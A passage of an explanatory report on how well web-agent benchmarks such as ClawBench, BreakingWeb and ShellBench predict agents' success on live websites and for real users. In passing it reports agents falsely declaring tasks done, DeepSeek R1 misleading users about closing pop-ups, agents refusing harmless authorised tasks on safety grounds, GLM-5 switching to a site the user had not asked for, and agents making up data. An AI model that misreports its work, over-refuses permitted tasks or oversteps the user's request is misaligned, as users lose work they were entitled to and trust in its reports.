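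Results varied more between individual changes than the averages show. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 were almost level on the unchanged sites, at 55.0% and 55.5%. Opus led by 10 percentage points when the page displayed a notice that some buttons needed a double click, while GPT-5.2 led by 7.5 when the layout was distorted. A company whose staff use one awkward website may therefore learn more from testing agents on that site than from an average over many kinds of change.

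Changes to a site can also shrink one model's lead over another without erasing it. Gemini 3.1 Pro was 8.9 points ahead of Gemini 3 Flash on the unchanged BreakingWeb sites but only 1.9 ahead on the changed ones. If Flash is much cheaper or faster for a user, the smaller lead could change which model is worth using.

It is less clear whether faults lower scores more on hard tasks than on easy ones. Yin and colleagues sort their tasks into five difficulty levels, but they break down their main results by the type of recovery an agent needs, not by difficulty. The answer probably depends on how faults occur. If every action has a 35% chance of failing, an agent that retries until each action succeeds will meet about two failures in a four-step task and between seven and eight in a 14-step task. Long tasks would then become much harder. If each task has one fault regardless of length, long tasks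 would not become harder for this reason.

Nor do these drops show how far success would fall in ordinary use, because the testers put a fault or change into every altered run. If a share *q* of a user's tasks met changes like those in BreakingWeb, the expected success rate would be

(1 − *q*) × success on unchanged sites + *q* × success on changed sites

For Gemini 3.1 Pro and a *q* of 10%, this formula gives 0.9 × 72.1% + 0.1 × 44.5%, or 69.3%, a loss of less than three percentage points. With a *q* of 50%, the loss would be about 14 points. Controlled tests can measure the two success rates, but estimating *q* requires observing real websites.

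## Do scores carry over to real transactions on live websites?

Success rates on older benchmarks do not carry over to real transactions, at least for the models tested so far. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reported 92.8% on Online-Mind2Web. In a test published that April, the same model completed 6.5% of 153 everyday transactions, such as ordering food and applying for jobs.

The 86-point gap is a weaker measure of GPT-5.4's ability than it seems, because the model completed 25.5% of the same transactions in a different harness. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 61.4% in that harness.

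### Read and write tasks in 2025

Skyvern's *Web Bench*, from 2025, is an early comparison of read and write tasks. Skyvern built it with Halluminate because WebVoyager mostly tests reading. Web Bench has 5,750 tasks on 452 of the thousand sites with the most traffic. Each agent had up to 50 steps per task, and people checked the results.

Every agent did much worse on write tasks than on read tasks. Most failures on read tasks happened because the agent got lost on a site or extracted the wrong information. On write tasks, agents often declared success too early, for example by assuming that a click on "Submit" had worked when the site had responded with a CAPTCHA.

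Skyvern sells one of the agents in the comparison and supplied the browsers for competing models that had none of their own. Its agent came first on write tasks, while Anthropic's came first on read tasks and overall. Skyvern published the runs, so outsiders can check them, but the ranking on write tasks is weak evidence that its agent was better. The gap between read and write tasks is more credible because it appeared for all the agents, including Skyvern's.

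Part of that gap may come from Skyvern's definition of a write task, which includes logging in, passing two-factor authentication and downloading files. Some of these tasks therefore change nothing on the site, and a site can block an agent at the login page before the agent has anything to submit.

### How to test a purchase without making one

ClawBench, which Zhang and colleagues released in April 2026, contains only write tasks. Participants named websites they used regularly and proposed things they would submit there. Annotators turned the proposals into 153 tasks on 144 live platforms. They dropped tasks that required an identity document or a code sent to a phone, and tasks with an irreversible step they could not safely block.

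In one task, the agent has to order one Pad Thai on Uber Eats for delivery to the user's home, with the note "no peanuts". It starts with an empty browser and a folder about a fictional user, Alex Green, which contains an address, a CV and the login for a working email account. It also has a fake payment card. It has 30 minutes to place the order, including signing up if necessary.

To keep such orders from going through, a person first completes each task and identifies the web request that would make it final. On TaskRabbit, for example, this is the message the browser sends when the user confirms a booking. During the agent's run, software saves a copy of that request and blocks it. All earlier steps take place on the real site. The software blocked the final request in every human run. The agents' runs sent about 178,000 other requests that could have changed something. Zhang and colleagues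 inspected the 464 that looked most like submissions and found none with an irreversible effect.

A model judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then compares the agent's run with the person's, using the video, screenshots, web traffic, browser actions and the agent's messages. The agent may take a different route from the person but must reach an equivalent result. For the Pad Thai, Zhang and colleagues list four conditions: the agent reached the last step of the checkout, the basket holds exactly one Pad Thai, the address is right and the note is included.

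The human run gives the judge an example of a correct submission, but the judge can also treat one person's choice as a requirement. In the McDonald's order that Sonnet never completed, for example, the task specified one 20-piece McNuggets. Sonnet put a 20-piece box in the basket, and the judge counted it as the wrong item, apparently because the person had bought two 10-piece boxes.

Many of ClawBench's verdicts are also made without a captured submission. The judge passed 215 of the 1,224 runs in the main experiment, but the software intercepted a final request in only 111 runs. At least 104 of the passes, nearly half, therefore depend on the judge's reading of the rest of the record. Zhang and colleagues explain that tasks behind a payment wall have an interception rule that never matches, because the agent has no valid card. The Uber Eats task is one of these.

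### Results for eight models

All eight models ran in OpenClaw, an open-source harness that gives the model a text version of the page and, on request, screenshots.

| Model | Tasks completed | Success rate | Cost per task | Median run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51 | 33.3% | $7.51 | 9.9 min |
| Qwen 3.5 | 40 | 26.1% | $1.02 | 10.4 min |
| GLM-5 | 37 | 24.2% | $0.64 | 28.9 min |
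| Gemini 3 Flash | 29 | 19.0% | $1.55 | 12.0 min |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28 | 18.3% | $1.68 | 9.6 min |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15 | 9.8% | $3.34 | 15.5 min |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 6.5% | $1.91 | 3.3 min |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 5 | 3.3% | $0.11 | 7.6 min |

People took a median of 4.4 minutes. ClawBench has no human success rate to compare with the agents' scores, because the researchers kept only tasks that a person had completed.

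Sonnet led, but counting its failed runs, it cost about $23 per completed task, compared with less than $3 for GLM-5. GLM-5 reached the 30-minute limit on 69 tasks, so it might have completed more with extra time. The software stopped 131 of Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's runs after the model did nothing for five minutes.

The eight models all failed the same 68 of the 153 tasks (44%), and no task was completed by all eight. Sonnet's results varied a lot by subject. It completed 10 of the 16 shopping tasks but none of the eight job-search tasks.

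To check the judge, Zhang and colleagues had people review all the runs of two models. The judge and the reviewers agreed on 93.5% of Sonnet's runs. The reviewers passed 53 of them and the judge passed 51, so there is no sign that Sonnet favoured its own runs when judging.

The judge and the reviewers agreed on 85.0% of GPT-5.4's runs, but a judge that failed every run would have agreed with the reviewers on 91.5%. The judge passed 10 runs, the reviewers passed 13, and they disagreed on 23. Since 10 + 13 = 23, these figures imply that they never passed the same run.

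GPT-5.4's low total still seems sound. Its success rate would be only 15% even if every run that either the judge or the reviewers passed was a success. But the judge's verdicts are a poor guide to which tasks GPT-5.4 completed, and the count of 68 unsolved tasks may be somewhat too high because it relies on them.

### A newer harness and newer tasks

After the paper came out, Zhang and colleagues ran six models on the same 153 tasks in another harness, Hermes, and graded them by the same criteria. Three of the six had also run in OpenClaw.

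| Model | OpenClaw | Hermes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 61.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | 56.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.3% | 30.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.5% | 25.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | – | 24.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | – | 17.6% |

All three models scored 12 to 24 points higher in Hermes. Some of the websites may have changed between the two tests, but that is unlikely to explain gains this large. Steel.dev still listed 33.3% as the best ClawBench score in November, but that figure was therefore out of date, and the claim that even the best agent completes only one task in three no longer holds.

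The team has since added a second version of the benchmark, with 130 new tasks on 63 platforms. Zhang and colleagues score it in two stages. An agent must first trigger the right final request, and a model judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, then checks whether the contents of that request match the instruction. The lenient rule passes a request that doesn't contradict the instruction, while the strict rule fails an ambiguous one.

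| Model in Hermes | Final request sent | Passed, lenient rule | Passed, strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.6% | 44.6% | 24.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.4% | 35.4% | 18.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 48.5% | 34.6% | 17.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 43.9% | 33.9% | 12.3% |

Switching from one rule to the other nearly halves Opus 4.7's score. The judge probably labels many requests ambiguous because a final request can omit choices the user made earlier. It might contain an order number but not the dish, for example. The true success rate could be anywhere between the two figures, so this version is less useful for estimating how often an agent gets an order right.

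The harness also affects scores here. GLM-5.1 sent the right final request in 63 of the 130 tasks when run in Hermes and in none when run in OpenClaw. A score of zero for such a capable model looks more like a fault in the setup than a measure of skill. Zhang and colleagues have announced a sister project, *HarnessBench* (2026), to run one model in six harnesses on the original 153 tasks, but its results table still has only placeholders.

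These tables also stop at Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which Anthropic and OpenAI have since replaced. GPT-5.5 did very well on Odysseys in the CUAWright harness, so the newest agents may well score much higher on ClawBench than any agent listed above.

### Why did GPT-5.4 score so much lower?

The Hermes results allow a rough breakdown of the gap between 92.8% and 6.5%:

- Moving GPT-5.4 from OpenClaw to Hermes recovered 19 points.
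- Another 36 points separate GPT-5.4 from Opus 4.6 in Hermes. An agent could complete these tasks on these websites, but GPT-5.4 didn't.
- The last 31 points lie between Opus 4.6's score and the 92.8%. They could reflect harder tasks, blocked sites, faulty grading or OpenAI's undisclosed grading on Online-Mind2Web.

This is bookkeeping, not a measurement of causes. A third harness might suit GPT-5.4 better still and shrink the second part.

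**Harder tasks** are the cause of failure that the benchmark is meant to measure. An Online-Mind2Web task usually ends when the agent reaches the right page or list, but a ClawBench task continues through sign-up, personal details and a submission in which every important field must be right. Failing at these steps is evidence about the agent's ability.

**The harness** also differed. OpenAI tested GPT-5.4 from screenshots alone, while OpenClaw mainly gives it the text of the page. But in *UniClawBench* (2026), which also uses OpenClaw but has different tasks, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest pass rates of ten models, though both were below 50%. GPT-5.4's poor result on ClawBench therefore seems to come from the combination of model, harness and tasks, rather than from the harness alone.

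Early exits affected GPT-5.4 more than any other problem Zhang and colleagues recorded did. GPT-5.4 ended the run itself in 85 of its 153 tasks. Its median run had four browser commands and no web requests, so it apparently never loaded a website in at least 77 runs. On the Insurify form that took Qwen 3.5 about forty screens, GPT-5.4 quit without taking an action.

Such runs don't measure how well a model can fill in a form, although they still leave the user without a quote. They also don't fully explain the low score. Even if all 10 of GPT-5.4's successes came from the 68 runs that it didn't end itself, its success rate on those runs was only 15%.

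**Refusals** may explain some of the exits. Zhang and colleagues report that agents sometimes refused harmless tasks with real consequences because of safety policies, but they don't count how often GPT-5.4 did so. They told agents not to ask questions and authorised every action in advance, so a model that normally checks with the user before a purchase must either proceed or stop. OpenAI lets developers set their own confirmation policies for GPT-5.4, so this behaviour depends partly on configuration. Refusals show what a model will do under certain instructions rather than how skilled it is.

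**Stopping before the final step** is harder to classify. Zhang and colleagues examined 26 of Sonnet's failures and found seven in which it did most of the task but never submitted anything, which they describe as hesitation. An agent that has permission to place an order but leaves it in the basket has failed at part of the job, so it is fair to count that against its ability.

But at least one of the seven may be due to a fault in the test. On the cosmetics site Soko Glam, Sonnet put a cleanser and a serum in the basket, opened the checkout and began typing the address. The run ended in the middle of the street name, after less than three minutes. By then, the checkout page had already sent a preliminary request with an empty address, which the interception software treated as the order. According to Zhang and colleagues, the software shuts down the agent as soon as it intercepts a request.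 It seems likely that the test cut Sonnet off and that Sonnet did not hesitate.

GPT-5.4 can also do very well on real websites under other conditions. In OpenAI's announcement, a customer reports that the model succeeded on the first attempt 95% of the time across about 30,000 portals for property taxes and homeowners' associations. This is weak evidence because it is a testimonial that doesn't describe the tasks. But it fits the idea that an agent can be reliable on one familiar kind of site, in a harness built for the purpose, and poor on a mixture of unfamiliar ones.

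### When the website turns the agent away

Many websites try to block automated visitors, some of them to stop fraud, fake accounts or mass copying of their content. Their defences may not distinguish bots that do these things from an agent ordering dinner on a user's behalf.

Eight of the 26 Sonnet failures involved such a defence, and in another five Sonnet got stuck at a login or sign-up page. If defences were involved in the same share of all 102 of Sonnet's failures in OpenClaw, sites blocked about 31 runs, and Sonnet completed 51 of the other 122, or 42%. The sample is small, so the true number of blocked runs could easily be 50% lower or higher.

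In one blocked run, GLM-5 had to apply for a flat on the property site Zillow, but a check that visitors are human stopped it. GLM-5 correctly recognised the problem and moved to a different rental site, where it got no further than the search box. Although the block doesn't show whether GLM-5 can complete a rental application, the switch to another site is evidence about its judgement. The user had asked for Zillow, so a short report that Zillow had refused access would have been more useful.

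Zhang and colleagues instruct ClawBench's judge to fail any run that a CAPTCHA stops, and they expect the agent to attempt the CAPTCHA. An agent that declines on principle therefore gets the same score as one that tries and fails. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026), Claude's browser extension refused 20 times to attempt one type of human-verification check, and some Claude-based agents cited safety guidelines when they refused. A site owner might consider these refusals correct.

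Blocking is common outside benchmarks too. In *Get In, Decide, Prove*, de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) visited 555 merchant sites with software that openly identified itself as automated. The software could not read the home page at 105 of them (18.9%). The share was 8% for sports and venue sites, 29% for retail sites and 43% for the 35 travel sites. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) similarly reports that sites refused declared AI agents about one time in five overall. An agent that books travel may therefore fail far more often than an equally skilled one that buys concert tickets.

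Blocking also affects read benchmarks, but their testers can remove the affected tasks. *Back to Basics* (2026) drops 20 of Online-Mind2Web's 300 tasks because nine websites blocked the testers' network. For the one configuration run on both the full and reduced sets, this raised the score only from 25.7% to 26.1%. Blocking when an agent first reaches a site therefore probably explains little of the difference between Online-Mind2Web and ClawBench scores for most agents. But ClawBench tasks continue to sign-up and payment pages, where sites have more reason to check who is visiting.

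An agent can also get into a site and still be unable to complete the task properly. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues describe a resort whose page gave a nightly rate, including a mandatory charge, but did not mention tax. An agent with a fixed budget could read the whole page and still not know whether the stay was affordable. They could determine the full price at only 18 of the 330 online stores they assessed. In such cases a careful agent would ask the user, but ClawBench doesn't allow that.

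### Does the ranking carry over?

A buyer could live with lower success rates if benchmarks at least put the agents in the right order. The evidence on this is mixed. Four of the models in OpenClaw also ran on the unchanged imitation websites that Yin and colleagues built for BreakingWeb:

| Model | BreakingWeb, unchanged sites | ClawBench, OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.1% | 9.8% |
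| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.2% | 19.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 61.3% | 6.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.3% | 33.3% |

The order reversed for four of the six pairs of models, and the model that ranked last on the imitation sites ranked first on the live ones. The harness also differed (BreakingWeb uses Browser-Use), so the table doesn't show that the imitation sites caused the reversals.

Odysseys was a better guide to the models' ranking in Hermes. Of the four models with launch results on Odysseys and scores in Hermes, Opus 4.6 came first on Odysseys, followed by GPT-5.4, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini. Five of the six pairs rank the same way on ClawBench. The exception is GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.4 was only five tasks ahead on Odysseys but 48 behind on ClawBench, so their similar Odysseys results were badly misleading about which one could place an order.

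## Does a higher score mean better results for the people who use an agent?

No published study appears to have tested whether web agents with higher benchmark scores give their users better results. In the closest test, on coding agents, users preferred a model that had scored lower than a competing model on six of seven benchmarks. The rest of the evidence is indirect and consists mostly of records of what people ask agents to do and tests built from real requests.

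### What a direct test would need

A direct test would measure the same agents twice, once on a benchmark and once in use. Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, call what it would measure predictive validity: the correlation between agents' ranking on a test and their ranking on work outside the test. For web agents, such a study would have to meet some demanding conditions:

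- The "same agent" must mean the same model in the same harness. One record of results on REAL, the sandbox by Garg and colleagues, lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking at 72%, 41% and, in Browser Use, 35%, although the entries may not cover the same tasks.
- The tasks must be a representative sample of what users asked for, including requests they abandoned halfway.
- Someone must record whether each task succeeded, for example whether the right order arrived, without relying on the agent's own report.
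- Users must get their agents at random. Otherwise the better agent may simply receive the harder tasks.

The companies that run agents hold much of the data on how well they serve users, but often lack benchmark scores to compare it with. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that 75% of the teams in its case studies evaluated their agents without benchmark sets. Those teams relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which give different users different versions of an agent. The best-documented use of a browser agent is in Perplexity's Comet browser, but *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found no published benchmark results for Comet.

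*CoArena* (Kovuru and Jannu, 2026) describes a system that could provide some of the user data needed to answer this question. Users submit tasks, two agents carry out each task at the same time on identical virtual desktops, and people pick the better result without knowing which agent produced it. The paper explains the design and the statistics but reports no results for real agents.

### The closest study covers coding agents

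*How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (Chen, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with about 15,000 users of OpenHands, a platform for coding agents. Models were randomly assigned to conversations, and users were prompted for a rating of up to five stars after each piece of work. Ratings for Claude Sonnet 4 were 5.9% higher than for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in one comparison, and 7.8% higher than for GPT-5 in another.

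Chen and colleagues then sorted the conversations into seven types of task and compared the ratings for each type with a matching benchmark. GPT-5 beat Sonnet 4 on six of the seven benchmarks, but users preferred Sonnet 4 on four of the seven types. On GAIA, the closest of these benchmarks to web browsing, GPT-5 led Sonnet 4 by 14.6%, but users rated it 7.8% lower on research tasks. Sonnet 4 scored no higher on GAIA than Claude 3.7, yet users rated it 11.6% higher.

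The correlations in the study are less convincing. Chen and colleagues report a correlation of 0.66 between the benchmark differences and the rating differences when Sonnet 4 replaced Claude 3.7. For GPT-5 against Sonnet 4, they report −0.18 in a table and −0.11 in the text, but the seven pairs of figures in the same table give about +0.3. With seven pairs, a correlation must exceed about 0.75 to be statistically significant, and none of these does. The overall preference for Sonnet 4 was significant, and it is better evidence that users can prefer a model with lower benchmark scores.

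Ratings are also an imperfect measure of results. Users rated only about 5% of their interactions, and those who did tended to send more messages than those who didn't. Conversations with GPT-5 had 32% fewer user messages, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that people gave up. Users would also send fewer messages if the agent needed less help, but they pushed 16% less code to their projects, which fits better with giving up.

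*BrowserArena*, a smaller study of web agents, shows a similar problem. Paid participants submitted 109 usable tasks, watched two agents attempt each one and voted for the better. DeepSeek R1 came first of five models, though it was the only one that couldn't see screenshots, and in follow-up tests it consistently misled users about having closed pop-up banners. Each model took part in only about 44 contests, so R1's lead could be due to chance. Voters may also have rewarded a convincing account of the work. The study didn't separately record whether each task succeeded, so the votes can't show which explanation is right.

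### Why a handful of agents can't establish a ranking

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree. If *n* agents appear in both and *d* is the difference between an agent's two ranks, then, without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) ÷ (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, is 1 when models rank in the same order on two benchmarks, −1 when the order is reversed, and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. Four models have scores on both BreakingWeb's unchanged sites and ClawBench in OpenClaw. Their ranks differ by 2, 0, 1 and 3, and the squares of these differences sum to 14, so ρ = 1 − 6 × 14 ÷ 60 = −0.4. For the four models with scores on both Odysseys and ClawBench in Hermes, ρ is 0.8.

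These seemingly opposite findings could both be due to chance, because four agents can finish in only 24 different orders. If two rankings were unrelated, their correlation would be 0.8 or higher in four of the 24 orders (17%) and −0.4 or lower in nine (38%). They would agree perfectly about once in 24 tries.

Patel and colleagues studied a larger competition, for agents that help maintain industrial equipment, and compared teams' ranks on a public test with their ranks on a hidden one. In the task-execution track, the correlation was −0.13 across the 13 teams they could compare. The 95% interval ran from about −0.64 to 0.45, which is compatible with either a strong reversal or moderate agreement. In the planning track, which had 20 teams, the order mostly held, with a correlation of 0.69, but the average score fell by 11.3 points on the hidden test.

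If a study finds a correlation of 0.7 between benchmark scores and users' results, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.1 to 0.9 with ten agents and 0.5 to 0.8 with fifty, by a standard approximation. The correlation also depends on which agents are included. A study that mixed GPT-4o with the latest models would probably find a high correlation, because the old model would come last on both measures. Buyers usually choose among the leading agents, whose order is harder to predict.

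There is more evidence on whether benchmarks agree with one another. Patel and colleagues cite a comparison of six agent benchmarks in which the correlations between rankings ranged from 0.32 to 0.85. *OpenCUA* (2025) found that agents that chose more correct steps on recorded desktop tasks also completed more tasks in an interactive test. Neither result is based on data from people's actual use of agents.

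*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) found on eight benchmarks that agents' rankings hold up better than their absolute scores when testers run only some of the tasks. It argues that ranking agents is the more defensible use of a benchmark because it doesn't require assuming that the benchmark reliably measures the underlying ability. This seems right for ranking agents on the benchmark itself, but using that ranking to predict which agent will serve users better does require the assumption.

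### One agent, several success rates

Even if a benchmark measured every tier perfectly, its overall score would fit only users with the same mix of tasks. If *w* is the share of a user's tasks in each tier and *s* the agent's success rate there, the user should expect

success = *w*(easy) × *s*(easy) + *w*(medium) × *s*(medium) + *w*(hard) × *s*(hard)

On Online-Mind2Web, Claude 3.7 completed 90.4% of the easy tasks, 49.0% of the medium and 32.4% of the hard. Operator completed about 83%, 58% and 43%. The table applies these rates to the benchmark's mix of easy, medium and hard tasks, and to the mixes of two invented users.

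| Easy / medium / hard tasks | Claude 3.7 | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web (about 28 / 48 / 25) | 56% | 61% |
| Mostly short tasks (70 / 25 / 5) | 77% | 75% |
| Mostly longer tasks (20 / 40 / 40) | 51% | 57% |

Changing the mix of tasks alone shifts Claude's success rate by up to 26 points. It also changes the agents' order, because Claude did better on easy tasks and Operator did better on the rest. Claude's two-point lead in the second row could be due to chance, but in general a different mix can reverse a ranking only if each agent is ahead in at least one tier.

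The calculation assumes that a user's easy tasks are as easy as the benchmark's, which nobody has checked. It also treats the mix of tasks as fixed, but people learn which tasks to give an agent. A user who finds that an agent can't book trains will stop asking it to, and the agent's success rate will rise even though the agent hasn't improved.

### What people ask browser agents to do

Yang, Yonack and colleagues (2025), in *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents*, provide the best record of the mix of tasks people give agents. They studied Comet between July and October 2025 and used a classifier to label every agent request from a random sample of 100,000 of its agent's users. They counted a request only if the agent took control of the browser or acted in another application, such as an email program, which excluded ordinary questions.

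Productivity accounted for 36% of requests, learning and research for 21%, media for 16% and shopping for 10%. The table lists the ten most common tasks, and its last column roughly classifies them by whether they change anything.

| Task | Share of requests | Read or write |
|---|---|---|
| Help with course exercises | 9.4% | Either |
| Summarise or analyse research | 6.7% | Read |
| Create or edit documents and forms | 6.6% | Write |
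| Search for products | 6.4% | Read |
| Search for research | 6.0% | Read |
| Summarise or analyse product information | 5.2% | Read |
| Manage account settings or profiles | 4.3% | Write |
| Summarise or analyse course materials | 3.7% | Read |
| Navigate courses | 3.3% | Read |
| Search social media posts or messages | 3.3% | Read |

Yang and colleagues say these ten tasks represent 55% of requests, but that figure is a sum of overlapping shares. Many requests involve both of the research tasks in the table, so the shares for those two tasks add up to nearly 13%, although research as a whole makes up only 8% of requests. At most about 45% of requests can involve one or more of the ten tasks.

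The list does not include buying something, the typical write task in a benchmark. Seven of the ten tasks mainly involve finding or summarising information, so the low scores on ClawBench, which has only write tasks, may be a poor guide to how well agents do most of what Comet's users wanted. Read benchmarks are not a close match either. Google Docs, email services and LinkedIn together received about a third of the requests, and all three normally require a login, but WebVoyager excludes sites that require one.

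The mix of requests also varies by occupation. Learning made up 43% of students' requests and travel less than 4%, while travel made up 35% of requests from people in hospitality and tourism. Operator's 35% success rate on Booking.com in one benchmark would matter far more to them than to students.

Comet's users at the time were early adopters, and the study excluded enterprise customers. People who had access before the general release in October were a third of users but made two thirds of the agent requests. The classifier chose the right task for about 81% of test requests. Most importantly, Yang and colleagues didn't grade requests by difficulty or record whether the agent completed them. They leave the agent's performance and common failures to later work.

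Perplexity has since published a follow-up on how agents affect knowledge work. *Perplexity co-authored the study that praises its own AI agents*, an article in the trade publication PPC Land, notes that the data came from Perplexity and that three of the four authors work there. Most of the first study's authors also worked at Perplexity. This is a bigger concern for a claim that an agent works well than for a count of what people asked it to do.

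Without a record of how difficult real tasks are, nobody can say which row of the task-mix table is closest to real use. Most of the browsing sessions collected for Odysseys were too short to challenge a strong agent, which suggests that real use includes many easy tasks. But people did these tasks themselves, and they may prefer to delegate the longer ones.

### Tests modelled on real requests

Another approach is to build a benchmark from users' requests. *ShellBench* starts from 10.5 million requests to personal AI assistants that users had agreed to share. Its makers used a computer to group similar requests and kept the 250 largest groups. A model read 100 requests from each group, discarded 17 groups as incoherent and wrote a typical scenario for each remaining group. Developers then turned scenarios into 100 tasks, each with a realistic set of files, and four people other than the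 developer reviewed each task.

In one task, the agent has to choose a restaurant that everyone in a group can reach, afford and eat at. An old listing shows one restaurant as open, but an email shows that it is closed for a private event that evening. Another has a free table, but at a more distant branch. The agent must also name the files that support its choice.

GPT-6 Astra had the highest average, completing 62.5% of attempts across the harnesses and effort settings. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 58.8%, but reached 66.4% at its highest effort setting. GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 61.4%, at an estimated cost of $0.19 per attempt compared with $1.10 for GPT-6 Astra. Including failed attempts, each completed task cost about $0.31 with GPT-6.1 Sol and $1.76 with GPT-6 Astra. Many users would notice that difference more than one percentage point in the success rate.

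These scores don't measure how often the models satisfy real users, partly because the grading is strict. In the restaurant task, 828 of 846 attempts chose the right place but only 220 passed, and 518 failed solely because they didn't name all the required files. The request did ask for the sources, but someone who only wanted a restaurant table might well have been happy with most of those answers.

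The choice of tasks also affects how high scores are. The tasks' subjects come from real use, but their difficulty partly reflects what the makers wanted to test. During development, an automated review considered each task's difficulty, using trial runs by GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. The makers also planted complications such as outdated records and phishing emails. The benchmark omits rare kinds of request and counts each task equally, however many real requests it represents.

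ShellBench covers much more than browsing, but its agents never have to operate a live website. They work through a terminal, tools and direct connections to applications, and their files include saved web pages. The results can still show differences that a browser test misses. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 98% on Artificial Analysis's office tasks in the browser. On ShellBench, Astra averaged 62.5% and Opus 47.0%. The harnesses differed, but the office scores alone would have given a buyer no reason to expect a gap that large.

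*AlphaEval* (2026) applies a similar idea to companies, with 94 tasks based on the requirements of agents in commercial use. It criticizes most benchmarks for starting from finished work, whose requirements are already clear. People who ask an agent for help often haven't worked out their requirements yet.

### One success or five in a row

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of getting a weekly grocery order right five weeks in a row, if its runs are independent. For a 90% chance of five successes in a row, it would need a success rate of about 98% per run.

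However, runs of the same task are usually not independent. At the other extreme, an agent might always succeed on nine tasks out of ten and always fail on the tenth. Its success rate would still be 90%, but 90% of users with a weekly task would get five successes in a row, and the other 10% would get none.

ShellBench's repeated attempts fall between these extremes. If runs were independent, GPT-6 Astra's 62.5% success rate would mean passing all three attempts on 24% of tasks and at least one on 95%. The actual figures were 48.8% and 75.1%. Astra passed about half the tasks every time, failed a quarter every time and was inconsistent on the rest. *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* (Koc, 2026) notes that some of this inconsistency may come from the model judge, because it graded each run only once.

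This makes a trial run more informative than one would expect from the overall score. After one success on a task, the chance that two more attempts would also succeed was 78% (48.8 ÷ 62.5), compared with 39% if runs were independent. Carefully checking an agent's first grocery order therefore helps a user judge whether it will get later ones right. The 78% figure may be too optimistic for live websites, where products sell out and pages change from week to week.

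### Instructions that arrive one at a time

Most benchmarks give the agent a complete instruction at the start. In *RealWebAssist*, Ye, Shi and colleagues recorded what people say when they can direct an assistant as they go. Ten participants from a US university each spent 40 minutes on open-ended tasks, such as buying an outfit for a formal event, while an experimenter operated the computer for them. The recordings contain 1,885 spoken instructions in 107 tasks on 66 websites.

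People gave instructions that made sense only in context. A participant might ask for the cheapest product, look at the reviews, and then say to go back and select the one to the right. Instructions also became shorter as the participant and their partner got used to each other. One participant explained step by step how to enter flight dates, and later covered hotel dates in one sentence.

Ye and colleagues then tested models offline on the saved pages. The best combination used OpenAI's o3 to interpret each instruction and a smaller model to find where to click. It got 76.7% of steps right but completed only 14.0% of whole tasks. The human operator got 99.2% of steps right and completed 93.4% of tasks. In one case, the participant had opened two search results in new tabs and asked to look at "the first one we just opened", but the agent went back to the first search result instead of the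 first new tab.

The task score shows how well an agent would do for a user who gives all the instructions and never corrects a mistake, because a task counts as completed only if every action is right. The step score is calculated as if everything before the current step had gone well, which would be true if the user fixed each error immediately. Such a user would eventually finish every task, but would have to correct the agent about once every four steps, or at least four times in an average task. Many people would find it quicker to do the task themselves.

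The models tested were from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. The participants were few and young, and the researchers chose their goals for them. The test didn't let the agent ask what a participant meant, as a human assistant would when "the first one" could mean two things.

### Help from users, and errors they don't notice

Testing an agent without human help may underestimate what it can achieve in real use, where people can correct it. A user can often solve in seconds a CAPTCHA that would end a benchmark run. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) lists such barriers among the reasons why test results may not match results in use. It also cites cybersecurity tests in which agents' performance kept rising as they processed more text, up to 50 million tokens, so a test with a lower token limit would understate what they can do.

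Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how much people intervene, mainly in its coding agent, Claude Code. The typical turn lasted about 45 seconds before Claude finished, asked something or was interrupted. When Claude stopped on its own, the most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches (35%). Users most often interrupted to supply missing information or a correction (32%). Agents in ClawBench are told not to ask questions, so the benchmark excludes much of this exchange.

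Users supervise differently as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code act without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving every action to watching for problems.

Anthropic also estimates that people were involved in some way in 73% of the actions agents took through its developer platform, and that 0.8% of actions were irreversible. The low second figure doesn't mean that few web tasks end in an irreversible action. An agent can take more than a hundred actions to fill in a form and only one to submit it, so even if every run ended in an irreversible purchase, the share of irreversible actions could be below 1%.

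Working with an agent also takes effort. Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, watched 31 people try Operator and another agent, Manus. The participants were generally impressed, but they often had wrong expectations of what the agents could do, and the agents collaborated poorly. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compared agents with human workers and found that the agents were at least 88% faster and 90% cheaper, but they produced lower-quality work and sometimes made up data. A user can spend some of the saved time checking the work, if checking is much quicker than doing the task.

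Whether users check can matter more than a few points of benchmark score. Suppose that an agent saves ten minutes when it succeeds. A failure that the user notices costs five minutes, and one that the user misses costs two hours, perhaps because a hotel booking is for the wrong night. Checking takes one minute and catches nine errors in ten. The average gain per task would be:

| Agent's success rate | User never checks | User always checks |
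|---|---|---|
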